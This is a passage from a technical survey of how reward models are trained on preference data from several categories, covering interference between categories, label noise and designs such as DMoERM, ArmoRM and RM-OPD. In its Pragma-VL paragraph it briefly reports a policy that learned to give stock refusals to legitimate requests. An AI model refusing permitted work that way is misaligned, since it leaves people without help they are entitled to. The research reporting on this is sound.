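The size of each dataset also matters. Zeng, Dai and colleagues (2023) point out in *On Diversified Preferences of Large Language Model Alignment* that pooling datasets weights each one by its share of the pool. The largest of their five datasets has 92,858 training pairs and the smallest 17,106, which would have made up 43 and 8 percent of the mixture. To correct for this, they resampled each dataset to about 40,000 pairs.

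Categories with equal numbers of pairs can have unequal influence on a generative reward model, because some need longer judgements. Su and colleagues drew equal numbers of maths, code and safety prompts, but maths accounted for 63 percent of the tokens their model generated, code for 22 percent and safety for 15 percent. When they removed the correction for this imbalance from their training method, accuracy fell by 3.4 points on code and 2.5 on safety, and stayed the same on maths.

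### When one category has noisier labels

Random label errors within a category shrink the gaps between the rewards for its responses. If the model is trained only on that category, the errors don't change how it ranks the responses, but in a model trained on several categories, they can reverse the ranking.

Suppose a small reward model can't distinguish chat from code and learns one rule about length for both. In chat, 90 percent of people prefer the longer response, while in code 90 percent prefer the shorter one. With equal amounts of clean data from each, half the labels favor the longer response, so the model learns to ignore length.

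If annotators reverse 10 percent of the chat labels and 30 percent of the code labels, the longer response wins 82 percent of the labels in chat and 34 percent in code, or 58 percent overall. A model trained on both categories learns to score longer responses 0.32 points higher, which is the wrong order for code. A model trained on the noisy code labels alone would learn the right order, since the shorter response wins 66 percent of them.

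More generally, a category shifts the pooled labels away from an even split by

s × (1 − 2e) × (p − ½)

where s is its share of the data, e its flip rate, and p the share of people who prefer the longer response. A flip rate of 30 percent reduces the influence of the code labels to 40 percent of what it would be with clean labels, and one of 10 percent reduces that of the chat labels to 80 percent. The developer would need twice as many code pairs as chat pairs to make up the difference.

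A model that can fully separate the two categories avoids the reversal but has smaller gaps in code. Most models probably fall in between.

Giving the noisy category a larger share also has a drawback. *Minibatch Selection for Language Models via Partition Matroid Constrained Gradient Matching* (2026) warns that even equal quotas can over-emphasise noisy categories in a given step, which makes gradients more variable and training less stable. That paper studied language models, not reward models. Noisy labels carry less information, so each extra code pair adds little signal and a lot of variation to the gradient. The mixing experiments below don't vary label noise, so they can't test the reversal, which is a prediction from arithmetic.

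### Roleplay, chitchat and text creation

Quan trained reward models on every combination of three categories and tested each model on all three. The base model has 1.8 billion parameters.

| Training data | Roleplay | Chitchat | Text creation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roleplay | 56.7% | 51.1% | 49.8% |
| Chitchat | 52.4% | 54.3% | 50.3% |
| Text creation | 50.8% | 51.0% | 58.1% |
| Roleplay and chitchat | 54.2% | 52.6% | 50.2% |
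| Roleplay and text creation | 53.3% | 50.9% | 55.6% |
| Chitchat and text creation | 51.7% | 52.5% | 56.4% |
| All three | 52.0% | 51.5% | 54.8% |

In each category, the model trained on the full mixture scored 2.8 to 4.7 points lower than the model trained on that category alone, even though the mixture included all the same pairs.

All of these scores are close to the 50 percent expected from guessing. Given how often Quan's annotators agreed, a perfect model could have scored about 85 percent, so even the best model had learned little. The results don't include test-set sizes or error bars. If the test set had 400 pairs, each score would have a standard error of about 2.5 points, and most of the differences between scores could be due to chance.

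In each category, adding one other category lowered accuracy, and adding both lowered it further. This pattern is harder to dismiss because it is unlikely to be a coincidence, although the three columns aren't independent, since the same mixed models appear in each.

A later comparison in the same paper gives contrary evidence. Quan reports an ordinary reward model's accuracy in each of six groups of prompts and overall. According to the caption, the overall score comes from a model trained on all the data. The scores for chitchat and text creation exactly match the single-category results above, so the group scores seem to come from models trained separately on each group. Weighted by group size, the separate models average 58.3 percent, and the model trained on all the data scores 58.2 percent. The corresponding averages and overall scores are 59.4 and 59.2 percent with 7 billion parameters,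 and both are 60.5 percent with 14 billion.

If that reading is right, mixing barely lowered overall accuracy. The wider comparison includes objective and subjective knowledge questions, and gains there may have offset losses in roleplay and chitchat. Quan's three-category table is therefore reasonable evidence that some categories interfere in a small, weakly trained model, but it gives little reason to think that mixing generally lowers accuracy by several points.

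### Helpfulness and harmlessness

Bai and colleagues varied the mixture more finely, from all helpfulness data to all harmlessness data in steps of 10 percent. They trained models of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, on these mixtures. Each mixture had about 42,000 comparisons.

Models trained on only one of the two datasets scored far below 50 percent on the other, so they had learned something that regularly led them to the wrong response. A model trained only on helpfulness, for instance, may favour compliance whatever the request. Scores this low are stronger evidence of conflict between the datasets than scores near 50 percent, which would show only that the models had learned nothing useful for the other task.

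Mixing largely solved the problem, especially in large models. Their average accuracy across the two tests rose steeply once the training data included some of each kind of data, but changed little as the proportions varied. Small models' average accuracy peaked more distinctly near an even mix, so their developers would have to choose the proportions more carefully.

Because the total amount of training data was fixed, adding harmlessness data meant removing helpfulness data. A drop in helpfulness accuracy between two mixtures could therefore come from interference, fewer helpfulness examples, or both. A shortage of examples alone would not explain the below-chance scores, because it would leave a model near 50 percent.

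The datasets may also have been unusually easy to tell apart. Each conversation continued from the response the crowdworker picked, so conversations tended to improve in the helpfulness task and get worse in the harmlessness task. A reward model could use that difference to infer which standard applied, but the difference wouldn't be present in ordinary use.

Mixing slightly affected calibration. A model trained only on helpfulness was very well calibrated, while one trained on both datasets was slightly underconfident, meaning it was right a little more often than its score gaps implied.

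### Five datasets and four model sizes

Zeng and colleagues compared reward models trained on one dataset with models trained on five. The five were Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons, Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons, the OpenAssistant chatbot project's OASST1, OpenAI's WebGPT comparisons of answers researched on the web, and the summary comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues collected.

The table shows how many percentage points a model gained or lost on each test set when it trained on all five datasets instead of only the matching one. The averages are recalculated from the individual scores because several printed averages don't match those scores. Calibration error is the average difference between predicted and observed probabilities.

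| Test data | Pythia, 1.4B | Pythia, 2.8B | Llama 2, 7B | Llama 2, 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | −2.8 | −1.6 | −1.0 | −1.4 |
| Harmlessness | −4.5 | −4.1 | −2.1 | −0.9 |
| OASST1 | −2.3 | +2.5 | +1.0 | −0.6 |
| WebGPT | +0.3 | −0.5 | +4.9 | +4.9 |
| Summaries | −5.1 | −3.4 | +0.7 | −1.6 |
| **Average** | −2.9 | −1.4 | +0.7 | +0.1 |
| Calibration error, one dataset | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.033 | 0.028 |
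| Calibration error, all five | 0.054 | 0.046 | 0.057 | 0.056 |

The team concludes that larger models mitigate the harm from mixing. The averages support this less firmly than they seem to, because the two smaller models come from the Pythia family and the two larger ones from Llama 2. The improvement between 2.8 and 7 billion parameters could come from a better base model rather than from size. Within the Llama 2 family, the larger model gained less from mixing than the smaller one.

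The largest model's average also depends heavily on WebGPT. The model lost accuracy on each of the other four test sets, by 1.1 points on average. The test sets have about 900 to 2,350 pairs, so a difference between two scores has a standard error of up to about 2 points, and these small losses may be noise. The smallest model's losses of 4 to 5 points on harmlessness and summaries are probably real.

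Quan's results are less encouraging. A design with a separate model for each category beat one without that separation by about 3.7 points, whether the models had 1.8, 7 or 14 billion parameters. But the two designs also judged responses on different criteria, so interference may not explain the steady lead.

Training on mixed data worsened calibration at every model size, and at 13 billion parameters it doubled the calibration error while hardly changing average accuracy. Differences in label noise between datasets could cause this. Noisier labels require smaller gaps between the scores of preferred and rejected responses, so a model that uses a similar scale for every dataset will be overconfident on the noisier ones and underconfident on the cleaner ones. Zeng and colleagues instead attribute the worse calibration to reward models' tendency to give extreme scores, which they say grows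 as training widens the gaps. Their results can't distinguish between the two explanations.

### Adding maths, code and safety in turn

In a more recent experiment on generative reward models, Su and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek on about 25,000 preference pairs each from maths, code and safety. They rewarded the model through reinforcement learning when the verdict after its critique matched the label. The table gives its accuracy on RewardBench.

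| Training data | Safety | Maths | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 71.9% | 86.6% | 86.8% |
| Maths | 68.9% | 96.4% | 91.6% |
| Maths and code | 68.0% | 94.0% | 93.4% |
| Maths, code and safety | 82.2% | 92.6% | 93.8% |

The rows labeled "+Math", "+Code" and "+Safety" are cumulative, so each adds one category to the training data of the row above. The labels alone don't make this clear, but the paper calculates each drop from the row above, and the last row matches the scores it gives elsewhere for the model trained on all three categories.

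Adding code and safety data lowered maths accuracy by 3.8 points in total. Su and colleagues call this a "seesaw effect" and attribute it to conflicting gradients. They add that the reward makes it worse, because a single score for the verdict doesn't show which steps in the critique were wrong. The final model was still 6 points better at maths than the base model, and better at code and safety too.

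RewardBench has 447 maths items, so the loss of 3.8 points amounts to 17 items, and the 1.3 points lost when safety was added amount to only six. Averages over a broader set of tests, with four benchmarks in each category, suggest a different cause for the loss.

| Training data | Safety | Maths | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 59.9% | 73.7% | 62.9% |
| Maths | 56.3% | 83.9% | 68.6% |
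| Maths and code | 55.7% | 84.7% | 70.5% |
| Maths, code and safety | 75.2% | 81.8% | 71.8% |
| Matching category only (specialists) | 76.4% | 86.9% | 74.1% |

Here, adding code data slightly improved maths accuracy, and only safety data lowered it, by 3 points. This fits the idea that maths and code share standards of correctness while safety has different ones. But the evidence is weak, because two models trained only on maths, the maths specialist and the first model in the series, also differed by 3 points (86.9 and 83.9 percent).

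The comparison with specialists is more consistent, in that mixed training raised average accuracy less than specialist training did with both base models. Across 16 sets of test items, the specialists averaged 75.1 percent in their own categories, the mixed model 72.7 and the base model 63.1. With a different base model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the figures were 77.4, 71.5 and 66.3 percent. Mixed training achieved about four fifths of the specialists' improvement with the first base model and just under half with Qwen.

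### When mixing is worth the cost

Adding a category to the training data can raise accuracy on that category far more than it lowers accuracy on another. Averaged across four benchmarks, adding safety data raised safety accuracy by 19 points and lowered maths accuracy by 3. A developer whose chatbot will receive dangerous requests should accept the lower maths accuracy unless a separate safety model is available.

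Specialist models beat mixed models in several of these experiments, but only when the developer knew which specialist to use. Zeng and colleagues averaged the scores of their five single-dataset models on every pair. Accuracy was 53 to 58 percent, depending on model size, compared with 63 to 71 percent for a single model trained on the mixture. The specialists' scores often conflicted, and averaging them doesn't identify the one trained on the relevant kind of data.

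Mixing seems most useful for categories with little data of their own. WebGPT was the smallest of the five datasets, and mixing raised the larger models' accuracy on it by nearly 5 points. A model trained on only 17,000 pairs probably has more to learn from the other datasets than one trained on 90,000.

Training on several categories also lowers accuracy only a little when their standards are compatible. Bai and colleagues combined their helpfulness and harmlessness data with comparisons of summaries, and large reward models did as well on each as separately trained models. They describe the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness as "relatively unique". Zeng and colleagues' small models lost 3 to 5 points on the same kind of summary comparisons, so compatibility may depend on model size as well as on the categories.

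Mixing categories has also helped when training policies. In *Breaking Barriers* (2025), a policy trained on equal samples of maths, code and knowledge-intensive tasks scored 2.7 points higher in overall accuracy than policies trained on only one of these. Policies learn to produce answers rather than compare them, so the gain may be a different size for reward models.

Separating categories is therefore most justified for small reward models, for categories with opposed standards, and for categories that already have plenty of data. It is least justified when a category has few preference pairs or when the developer can't reliably identify the category of a new prompt.

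### Categories missing from the training data

Users will also send requests that fit none of the training categories, and how well a reward model handles them depends on what it learned from those categories. In the experiments by Su and colleagues, training on maths alone raised average code accuracy from 62.9 to 68.6 percent but lowered safety accuracy from 59.9 to 56.3 percent. Checking each step of an argument is useful for both code and maths, but less so for deciding whether to refuse a request.

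Training a reward model on more categories doesn't necessarily make it better at new ones. The model trained on maths, code and safety scored 58.1 percent on RM-Bench's ordinary chat pairs, compared with 59.4 percent for the base model. The difference is small, but there is no sign that the training improved the model's ability to judge quality in general.

In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) trained a reward model with 1 billion parameters on 25 random subsets of each of two public datasets, PRISM and Community. Each preference pair was in 20 of the 25 subsets, so they could compare the average probability that the model gave the human choice when it had trained on the pair and when it hadn't. A large difference means that the model had memorised the choice rather than learned a rule that predicts it.

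In PRISM, where responses come from 21 language models, the reward model's performance depended most on which language model wrote each response. The reward model learned to recognise the style of models that people usually preferred, and had to memorise the cases where people preferred a less popular model's response. In Community, it had more trouble with unseen choices by users with at most a secondary education. Nearly all of these users came from a second recruitment wave, and Verhoeven and colleagues conclude that the reward model had memorised a trait of that group. Neither pattern would help it judge a new category with different language models and users.

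On unseen pairs, the reward models relied more on simple features that often accompany human preference, such as length and compliance with the request. They recognised good long answers easily but had to memorise cases where people preferred a brief answer, sometimes a single word. In PRISM, they also had to memorise cases where people preferred a refusal. Such a reward model will do reasonably well on a new category where people like full, compliant answers, and badly on one where the right response is short or a refusal. That could explain why models trained only on helpfulness did worse than guessing on harmlessness.

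The study held out users, not categories, so applying its results to new categories is an inference. It also measured associations between features and performance but did not establish what caused the model's scores. A smaller set of runs with a larger model from the same family led to the same conclusions.

Benchmarks can hide the problem if they resemble the training data. RewardBench 2's developers reported a marked fall in accuracy after they removed prompts similar to those in common training datasets. Verhoeven and colleagues cite this result and recommend testing on user groups or response models that were absent from training.

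A low score on a new dataset doesn't show why a reward model failed. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) trains reward models on one source of helpfulness or harmlessness preferences and tests them on other sources of the same broad kind. It notes that each source has its own prompts, response styles, annotation rules and artefacts. A model might fail on a new source because people there have different preferences, or because the annotators followed different instructions when comparing similar answers. To separate these causes, a developer would have to change one at a time, for example by having the original annotators label prompts from the new category under the original rules.

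## Model designs for preference data from several categories

To keep categories from interfering with each other, a developer can train a separate reward model for each category, use one network with mostly shared parameters and a separate output for each category, or train separate models and merge them into one. Sharing more parameters reduces the compute needed to run the result, and data from large categories can improve predictions on small ones, but it also leaves more parameters over which the categories can conflict.

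### A reward model for each category

Meta trained two reward models for Llama 2 in 2023, one for helpfulness and one for safety. Each still saw some of the other's data, and about a tenth of the safety model's training mixture concerned helpfulness. To get a single reward, Meta used a fixed rule:

reward = safety score, if the prompt was tagged as risky or the safety score was below 0.15; otherwise, helpfulness score

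On an ordinary prompt, any response above the safety cut-off was scored on helpfulness alone. The drawback is that the reward jumps at the cut-off. If two responses both score 0.9 for helpfulness but 0.16 and 0.14 for safety, the first gets a reward of 0.9 and the second gets 0.14. For Llama 3, Meta used one reward model for all capabilities.

DeepSeek also trained separate models for DeepSeek-R1, its 2025 reasoning model. The helpfulness model learned from 66,000 preference pairs labelled by the company's own DeepSeek-V3 rather than people. DeepSeek-V3 judged each pair four times with the responses in random order, and DeepSeek kept only pairs with a clear average difference. The safety model learned from 106,000 prompts with responses labelled safe or unsafe. Because the models were separate, DeepSeek could train each on the kind of label that suited it. Safety labels can mark both responses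 to a prompt as unsafe, which a preference pair can't do, but they don't show which of two safe responses is more useful.

If each category has its own reward model, each prompt has to be matched with the right one. This is easy during policy training, when the developer chooses the prompts. Every general prompt in DeepSeek-R1's training came from either the helpfulness or the safety dataset, and the dataset determined which reward model was used. Matching is harder if the reward models are also used to choose among responses to live users' requests.

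The other drawbacks are harder to avoid. A small category can't benefit from a larger one's data, whereas the WebGPT dataset did benefit when Zeng and colleagues pooled their datasets. Each model also has its own scale, so a one-point improvement may mean much more in one category than in another. Unless the developer rescales the scores, the policy will learn most from whichever model has the widest spread of scores.

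### A router and experts for single criteria

Quan built DMoERM, short for "double-layer mixture-of-experts reward model", to deal with interference and label noise. A mixture of experts divides a task among several specialised networks, often using a small network to select which of them to use.

In DMoERM's outer layer, a small router, trained beforehand to recognise categories, sends each prompt to one of five reward models. Each model handles one category: text creation, roleplay, objective knowledge questions, subjective knowledge questions or chitchat. Only the selected model scores the responses.

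The inner layer separates criteria within a category. For roleplay, there are six, including empathy, conversational sense and how well the response conveys the relationship between the characters. Quan trained each category's model in three phases:

1. **The task model.** Starting from a general reward model, Quan adjusted all the parameters on 60 percent of the category's human-labelled pairs.
2. **The experts.** Quan then trained one expert per criterion with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the task model and learns a small correction to some of its weights. Baidu's Ernie Bot supplied the labels for each criterion. It judged every pair twice, with the responses in both orders, and Quan kept only the pairs on which the verdicts matched.
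3. **The combination.** Finally, Quan removed the experts' individual scores, joined their internal representations and trained a small two-layer network to turn these into one score. This phase used the other 40 percent of the human-labelled pairs and left everything else frozen.

The small network can learn interactions between scores that a weighted sum cannot represent. For instance, empathy may matter little in roleplay if the response is out of character.

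DMoERM passes its final score through a logistic function, so the score lies between 0 and 1. Training applies the Bradley–Terry loss to the difference between two scores, which can't exceed 1. The model therefore never gives a preference a probability above about 73 percent, however clear the preference is. It can still rank responses correctly, but this cap limits how well the reward gap can reflect a strong preference.

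On roleplay, test accuracy levelled off at 56 percent after the first phase and peaked at 68 percent in the third. The individual experts reached 80 to 86 percent on their own criteria, but those scores measure agreement with Ernie Bot's judgements of one quality, not with people's overall preferences.

The table shows accuracy across all the test data for three sizes of base model. The ensembles combine the scores of five reward models trained on the same data with different random seeds. Each uses the mean score, the lowest score, or the mean minus a penalty for disagreement.

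| Method | 1.8B | 7B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | 58.2% | 59.2% | 60.5% |
| Best ensemble | 62.6% | 63.6% | 65.1% |
| DMoERM without the router | 67.0% | 68.4% | 69.6% |
| DMoERM | 70.7% | 72.1% | 73.2% |

At the smallest model size, DMoERM was 6 to 8 points more accurate than the best other method in each of the five categories. The smallest DMoERM also beat ensembles of 14-billion-parameter models. It had no dedicated model for the remaining prompts, such as maths, code and translation, and on those it was only about 1 point ahead of GPT-4 prompted with one example.

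At the smallest size, separating categories accounts for at most 30 percent of this improvement. The version without the router is already 8.8 points better than a single reward model, and adding the router brings another 3.7. Even 30 percent may be too high, because the two versions also use different criteria. Empathy, for instance, is on the full version's lists for roleplay and chitchat, but not on the single list that the other version applies to every prompt. A fairer test would give both versions the same criteria.

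Some of the remaining advantage comes from the labels for single criteria, which the other reward models didn't have. Quan checked this by training the version without the router on a sixth of the data, so that it used about as many labels as the ensembles. It scored 64.1 percent at the smallest model size, 1.5 points above the best ensemble. The design therefore seems to help even when the number of labels is about equal, though by much less than the main comparison suggests.

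Quan also tested whether the scores remain reliable when they are used to select responses or train a policy. These tests covered only roleplay, and a larger reward model trained on Quan's data judged the results. In best-of-n sampling with up to 60,000 responses per prompt, the ensembles showed varying degrees of overoptimisation beyond about 8,000 responses, while DMoERM remained stable. DMoERM also did better than the ensembles when Quan trained the policy for 3,000 steps with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

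The judging model was trained on the same kind of data as DMoERM and may have shared some of its errors, so the human evaluation is more convincing. By the last checkpoint, annotators preferred DMoERM's results to those of the ensembles about 87 percent of the time with best-of-n sampling and 68 percent with reinforcement learning, on 100 prompts each. But none of these tests involved the router, so they are evidence for combining criteria, not for separating categories.

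Training one category's model took about 80 GPU-hours, eight times as many as an ordinary reward model of the same size, and DMoERM needs five such models. The labels from Ernie Bot cost about $3,000 in total. Scoring is also slower, because each expert changes the task model's weights and has to process the response separately. If the router assigns a prompt to the wrong category, a model trained to different standards scores the response, and nothing corrects the error.

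### One network with several outputs

Categories can share much more than this if a single network processes every response and has a separate output, or head, for each criterion. *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known model of this kind, ArmoRM, which has 8 billion parameters and 19 heads.

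The heads learn from ratings of individual responses. Five heads predict ratings from HelpSteer, where people scored helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Others predict GPT-4's ratings in UltraFeedback, safety labels from BeaverTails, or ratings of code for qualities such as style and readability. Wang and colleagues put all the ratings on a scale from 0 to 1 but did not merge similar criteria from different datasets. HelpSteer and UltraFeedback have separate helpfulness heads, for example, because different judges rated the responses under different instructions.

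A second small network, the gate, takes the prompt as input and gives each head a weight. The weights can't be negative and add up to 1. Suppose someone asks how to get into a locked house. One response gives full instructions and scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.2 for safety. Another suggests calling a locksmith and scores 0.4 for helpfulness and 0.9 for safety. If the gate gives helpfulness a weight of 0.8 and safety 0.2, the instructions have the higher weighted sum, 0.76 to 0.50. With the weights reversed, the locksmith response has the higher sum, 0.80 to 0.34.

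Unlike DMoERM's router, the gate doesn't need category labels. It was trained with the Bradley–Terry loss on about a million preference pairs, and it can divide the weight between criteria when a prompt fits more than one category.

Most of the heads gave higher scores to longer responses, and a gate with no negative weights can't correct that. Wang and colleagues therefore subtracted a multiple of the verbosity score from each head's score:

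adjusted score = score − λ × verbosity score

They set λ separately for each head so that its adjusted score was uncorrelated with verbosity across UltraFeedback. Each head's λ is then the same for every prompt, although some categories may call for longer answers than others.

Training the heads and the gate took little compute because the main network stayed frozen. That network came from an ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model, which is a natural baseline on RewardBench.

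| Model | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry model | 99.4% | 65.1% | 87.8% | 86.4% | 83.6% |
| ArmoRM | 96.9% | 76.8% | 92.2% | 97.3% | 89.0% |

RewardBench's overall score also includes some older test sets at half weight. On that score, ArmoRM came within 0.3 points of a reward model with 340 billion parameters, but the comparison doesn't separate the effects of the heads, the gate, the length correction and the extra training data. The largest gains were on hard chat and reasoning. The gate's training data included 80,000 pairs from OpenAI's collection of step-by-step maths solutions, which is also the source of many of RewardBench's maths pairs.

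Freezing the network prevents interference between heads because each head learns independently. However, the heads can then use only what the original reward model learned to represent. If that model's training blurred two criteria together, separate heads can't fully recover the difference. *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026) looks for interference in the representations that helpfulness and harmlessness share.

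Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, compared ArmoRM's internal workings with those of Skywork-Reward, a model of the same size with one output. For each of four qualities, Nadaf listed the ten parts of the network that contributed most to the score. The overlap between the lists for any two qualities was 0.82 to 1.00 in Skywork-Reward, where 1 means identical, but only 0.43 to 0.67 in ArmoRM. This suggests that ArmoRM relies on more specialised parts. However, Nadaf found that a part's measured contribution didn't predict how much the score changed when the part's activity was replaced, so the lists may not identify the parts that most affect the score.

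### Do the heads measure what their labels say?

Named heads should let a developer see why a response scored well, if the names are accurate. A May 2026 audit tested this by checking how often each head alone gave the higher score to the response people preferred.

On 800 pairs from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, only one of the 19 heads matched the human choice at least 65 percent of the time. The helpfulness head matched it 43 percent of the time, which is worse than guessing. On RewardBench, 17 heads reached the 65 percent threshold.

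The HH-RLHF result is weaker evidence against the heads than it looks. The low agreement Wu measured on that dataset implies that about a third of its labels are wrong, so even a perfect judge would score only about 67 percent. The 800 pairs were also the first in the file, not a random sample. If most of them came from the harmlessness task, a good helpfulness head could easily score below 50 percent, as Bai and colleagues' helpfulness-only models did.

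A more informative test in the audit used HelpSteer2, a later dataset with human ratings on the same five criteria as HelpSteer. The response pairs in this test differed by at least 2 points on one criterion and by at most 1 point on each of the others. The verbosity head picked the more verbose response in 95 percent of the verbosity pairs, and the complexity head picked the more complex one in 86 percent of the complexity pairs, though there were only 35 of these. The heads for helpfulness, correctness and coherence picked the response rated higher on their own criterion in 65 to 67 percent of pairs.

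The heads' names seem accurate for surface properties of a response, but only loosely accurate for properties that require judgement. The helpfulness and correctness heads had a rank correlation of 0.94 across the HH-RLHF responses, so they provide almost the same information, and raising the weight of one has nearly the same effect as raising the weight of the other.

The audit's results for other heads are less reliable. It uses the names "engagement", "relevance", "depth" and "harmlessness", which are not among the 19 that Wang and colleagues published, so some results may belong to heads other than the ones named. The five HelpSteer names match the published list.

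Separate heads can also help in training a policy. *Pragma-VL* (2026), a paper on models that process images and text, trained one head for helpfulness and one for harmlessness, then a third to combine their scores. With a single-head reward model, the policy learned to give stock refusals to both harmful and legitimate requests. The policy trained with separate heads had the best win rates for helpfulness and harmlessness on two test sets.

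### Merging models after separate training

Developers can also train models separately and then combine them into one, which avoids running several at once. The simplest way is to average their parameters. Ramé and colleagues proposed this for reward models in 2024 under the name WARM. Averaging works only for models fine-tuned from the same pretrained network, because the parameters of unrelated networks don't correspond to one another.

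The averaged model takes no more compute to run than one of the originals. Quirks from a single training run, such as a memorised wrong label, tend to cancel out, while patterns common to all the runs remain. This makes averaging better suited to noise than to conflicts between categories. If one model rewards warmth and another penalises it, the averaged model may do neither. Quan also objects that weight averaging struggles to capture nonlinear relationships.

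RM-OPD, by Su and colleagues, uses distillation, in which one model learns to imitate others. It applies to generative reward models. Su and colleagues first trained three specialist teachers, for maths, code and safety, and froze them. They then trained a single student, which started as a copy of the same base model, in repeated rounds:

1. The student receives a prompt with two responses and writes several critiques, each ending in a verdict.
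2. The prompt's category determines which teacher assesses the critiques.
3. For every token that the student wrote, the teacher calculates how likely it would have been to write that token at that point.
4. Training makes the token more likely if the teacher gave it a higher probability than the student did, and less likely if the teacher gave it a lower one.

The training signal for each token is

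log(teacher's probability) − log(student's probability)

with extreme values cut off at 10 and −10. Suppose the student writes that a proof is "correct" and gave that word a probability of 0.4, while the maths teacher, having noticed an error, gives it 0.1. The signal is −1.39, and the student becomes less likely to write the word there. A reward for the verdict alone can't single out a word like this. The student also learns from its own critiques and not the teachers', so it gets corrections for the kinds of mistakes it actually makes.

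RM-OPD multiplies each category's signal by the category's intended share of the tokens divided by its actual share, so that the long maths critiques don't dominate. With an intended share of one third each, the factors would average about 0.5 for maths, 1.5 for code and 2.3 for safety. The method recalculates them for each small batch.

The teachers also receive written criteria for their category, such as checking each step of a derivation or looking for needless refusals. The student doesn't receive these criteria, but learns to judge as if it had.

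Su and colleagues compared the student with a model trained by reinforcement learning on the same mixture of data. The table gives average accuracy across 16 test sets.

| Model | Qwen2.5-7B base | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B base |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed training | 71.5% | 72.7% |
| RM-OPD | 75.4% | 76.1% |
| Specialist teachers | 77.4% | 75.1% |

RM-OPD improved accuracy over mixed training by 4.0 percentage points with the Qwen base and 3.3 points with the DeepSeek base, which are relative gains of 5.5 and 4.6 percent. With Qwen, it recovered about two thirds of the accuracy that mixed training had lost. With DeepSeek, the student was more accurate on average than its teachers.

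The written criteria may explain how the student beat its teachers. In a narrower comparison across 12 sets of test items, the student averaged 79.5 percent and the teachers 79.1. Leaving the criteria out of the student's training lowered its score by 1.7 points, to below the teachers' level. The teachers had the criteria when they assessed critiques but not when they were tested. Mixed training didn't use the criteria either, so the criteria also account for part of RM-OPD's lead over it. Adding the criteria lengthened the critiques by about a quarter, which makes the model slower to use.

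The categories still interfered slightly with each other. Adding safety data lowered the student's maths accuracy by 1 point, compared with 3 points under mixed training. On ordinary chat, which none of the teachers had been trained on, the student scored 61.0 percent, against 58.1 for the mixed model. It was also better at picking the best of several pieces of creative writing, but worse at comparing creative writing in pairs, where it scored 65.0 percent against the mixed model's 67.7.

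The finished student needs no router, which is its main advantage over DMoERM. But a developer has to train four models to get it. The developer also needs access to the teachers' token probabilities, and the teachers must use the same vocabulary as the student, which rules out most commercial models. During training, each prompt goes to a single teacher, even if it involves both code and safety. The student also copies its teachers' mistakes, including those caused by wrong labels. Su and colleagues tested only models with 7 billion parameters.

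### Changing how one model trains

The remaining methods keep one model and one mixture of data throughout. MORE, proposed by Zeng and colleagues, changes the weight of each dataset at every training step. It calculates a gradient for each dataset, then chooses the weights, summing to 1, that minimize the length of the combined gradient. This largely cancels the directions on which the datasets disagree and keeps those on which they agree.

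In the earlier example of a model with two parameters, chat's loss fell fastest in the direction (2, 1) and code review's in the direction (−4, 1), where the first number is the weight on warmth and the second the weight on accuracy. MORE would multiply chat's direction by two thirds and code review's by one third, for a combined direction of (0, 1). The model would then rely more on accuracy, and its weight on warmth would not change.

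Gradient surgery (2020) starts from the same gradients but changes them directly. If two gradients conflict, it removes from each the part that points against the other, then combines what is left. The table shows how one step with a learning rate of 0.1 changes each loss.

| Method | Change in chat's loss | Change in code review's loss |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | +0.10 | −0.50 |
| MORE | −0.10 | −0.10 |
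| Gradient surgery | −0.11 | −0.36 |

Both methods keep the model from getting worse at chat, but they slow its progress on code review. With two categories, neither method raises either loss if the step is small enough. But where the gradients point in exactly opposite directions, no update remains, and the model can't improve on one category without losing accuracy on the other.

Zeng and colleagues intended MORE mainly to improve calibration on preferences that the datasets share. It could work badly when one category has noisier labels than the others, because it might favour that category. MORE tends to give more weight to categories with shorter average gradients, and random label errors shorten a category's average gradient. At the start of training, if 30 percent of a category's labels are flipped, its average gradient is 40 percent as long as it would be with correct labels.

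There is no direct evidence that gradient surgery works for reward models. *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery* applies the method separately to different parts of a network, but tested it on policies. The other 2026 work on repairing gradient conflicts also used policies.

Mix-GRM, from March 2026, changes how the model reasons about each category rather than changing the gradients. In *Beyond Length Scaling*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) distinguish broad critiques, in which the model judges the responses on many criteria, from deep ones, in which it first solves the problem and then uses the solution to judge the responses on a few criteria. They expected broad critiques to suit matters of preference, such as creative writing, and deep ones to suit questions with correct answers, such as maths.

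To create broad examples, they had a language model write several critiques of the same pair, then split the critiques into separate judgements, merged duplicates and dropped the rarest criteria. For deep examples, the language model solved the task itself and then rewrote up to three judgements using its solution. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 9,000 of these examples, then trained it further with reinforcement learning on 21,000 pairs labelled only with the correct verdict.

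| Critiques in training | Preference, before RL | Correctness, before RL | Preference, after RL | Correctness, after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 68.2% | 72.2% | 68.9% | 76.4% |
| Broad only | 69.3% | 70.2% | 71.0% | 71.5% |
| Deep only | 65.9% | 72.8% | 71.0% | 77.7% |
| Matched to the task | 70.0% | 73.5% | 72.6% | 78.7% |

Before reinforcement learning, using the wrong kind of critique lowered accuracy on both preference and correctness, as Zhang and colleagues had predicted. After reinforcement learning, the model trained only on deep critiques did as well on preference as the one trained only on broad critiques. Broad critiques still scored 5 points below ordinary ones on correctness. Deep critiques are therefore the better choice for a developer who can use only one form, although matching the form to the task added another 1.0 to 1.6 points.

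Mix-GRM needs no router or specialist teachers, because reinforcement learning strengthened the model's own tendency to use broad critiques for preference and deep ones for correctness. This suggests that some of the accuracy a reward model loses on mixed data could come from judging every category in the same way, which a developer can change without separating the categories. The experiment doesn't measure interference, however, since all four models trained on mixed data and there were no specialists for comparison.

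## Training methods that correct for noisy labels

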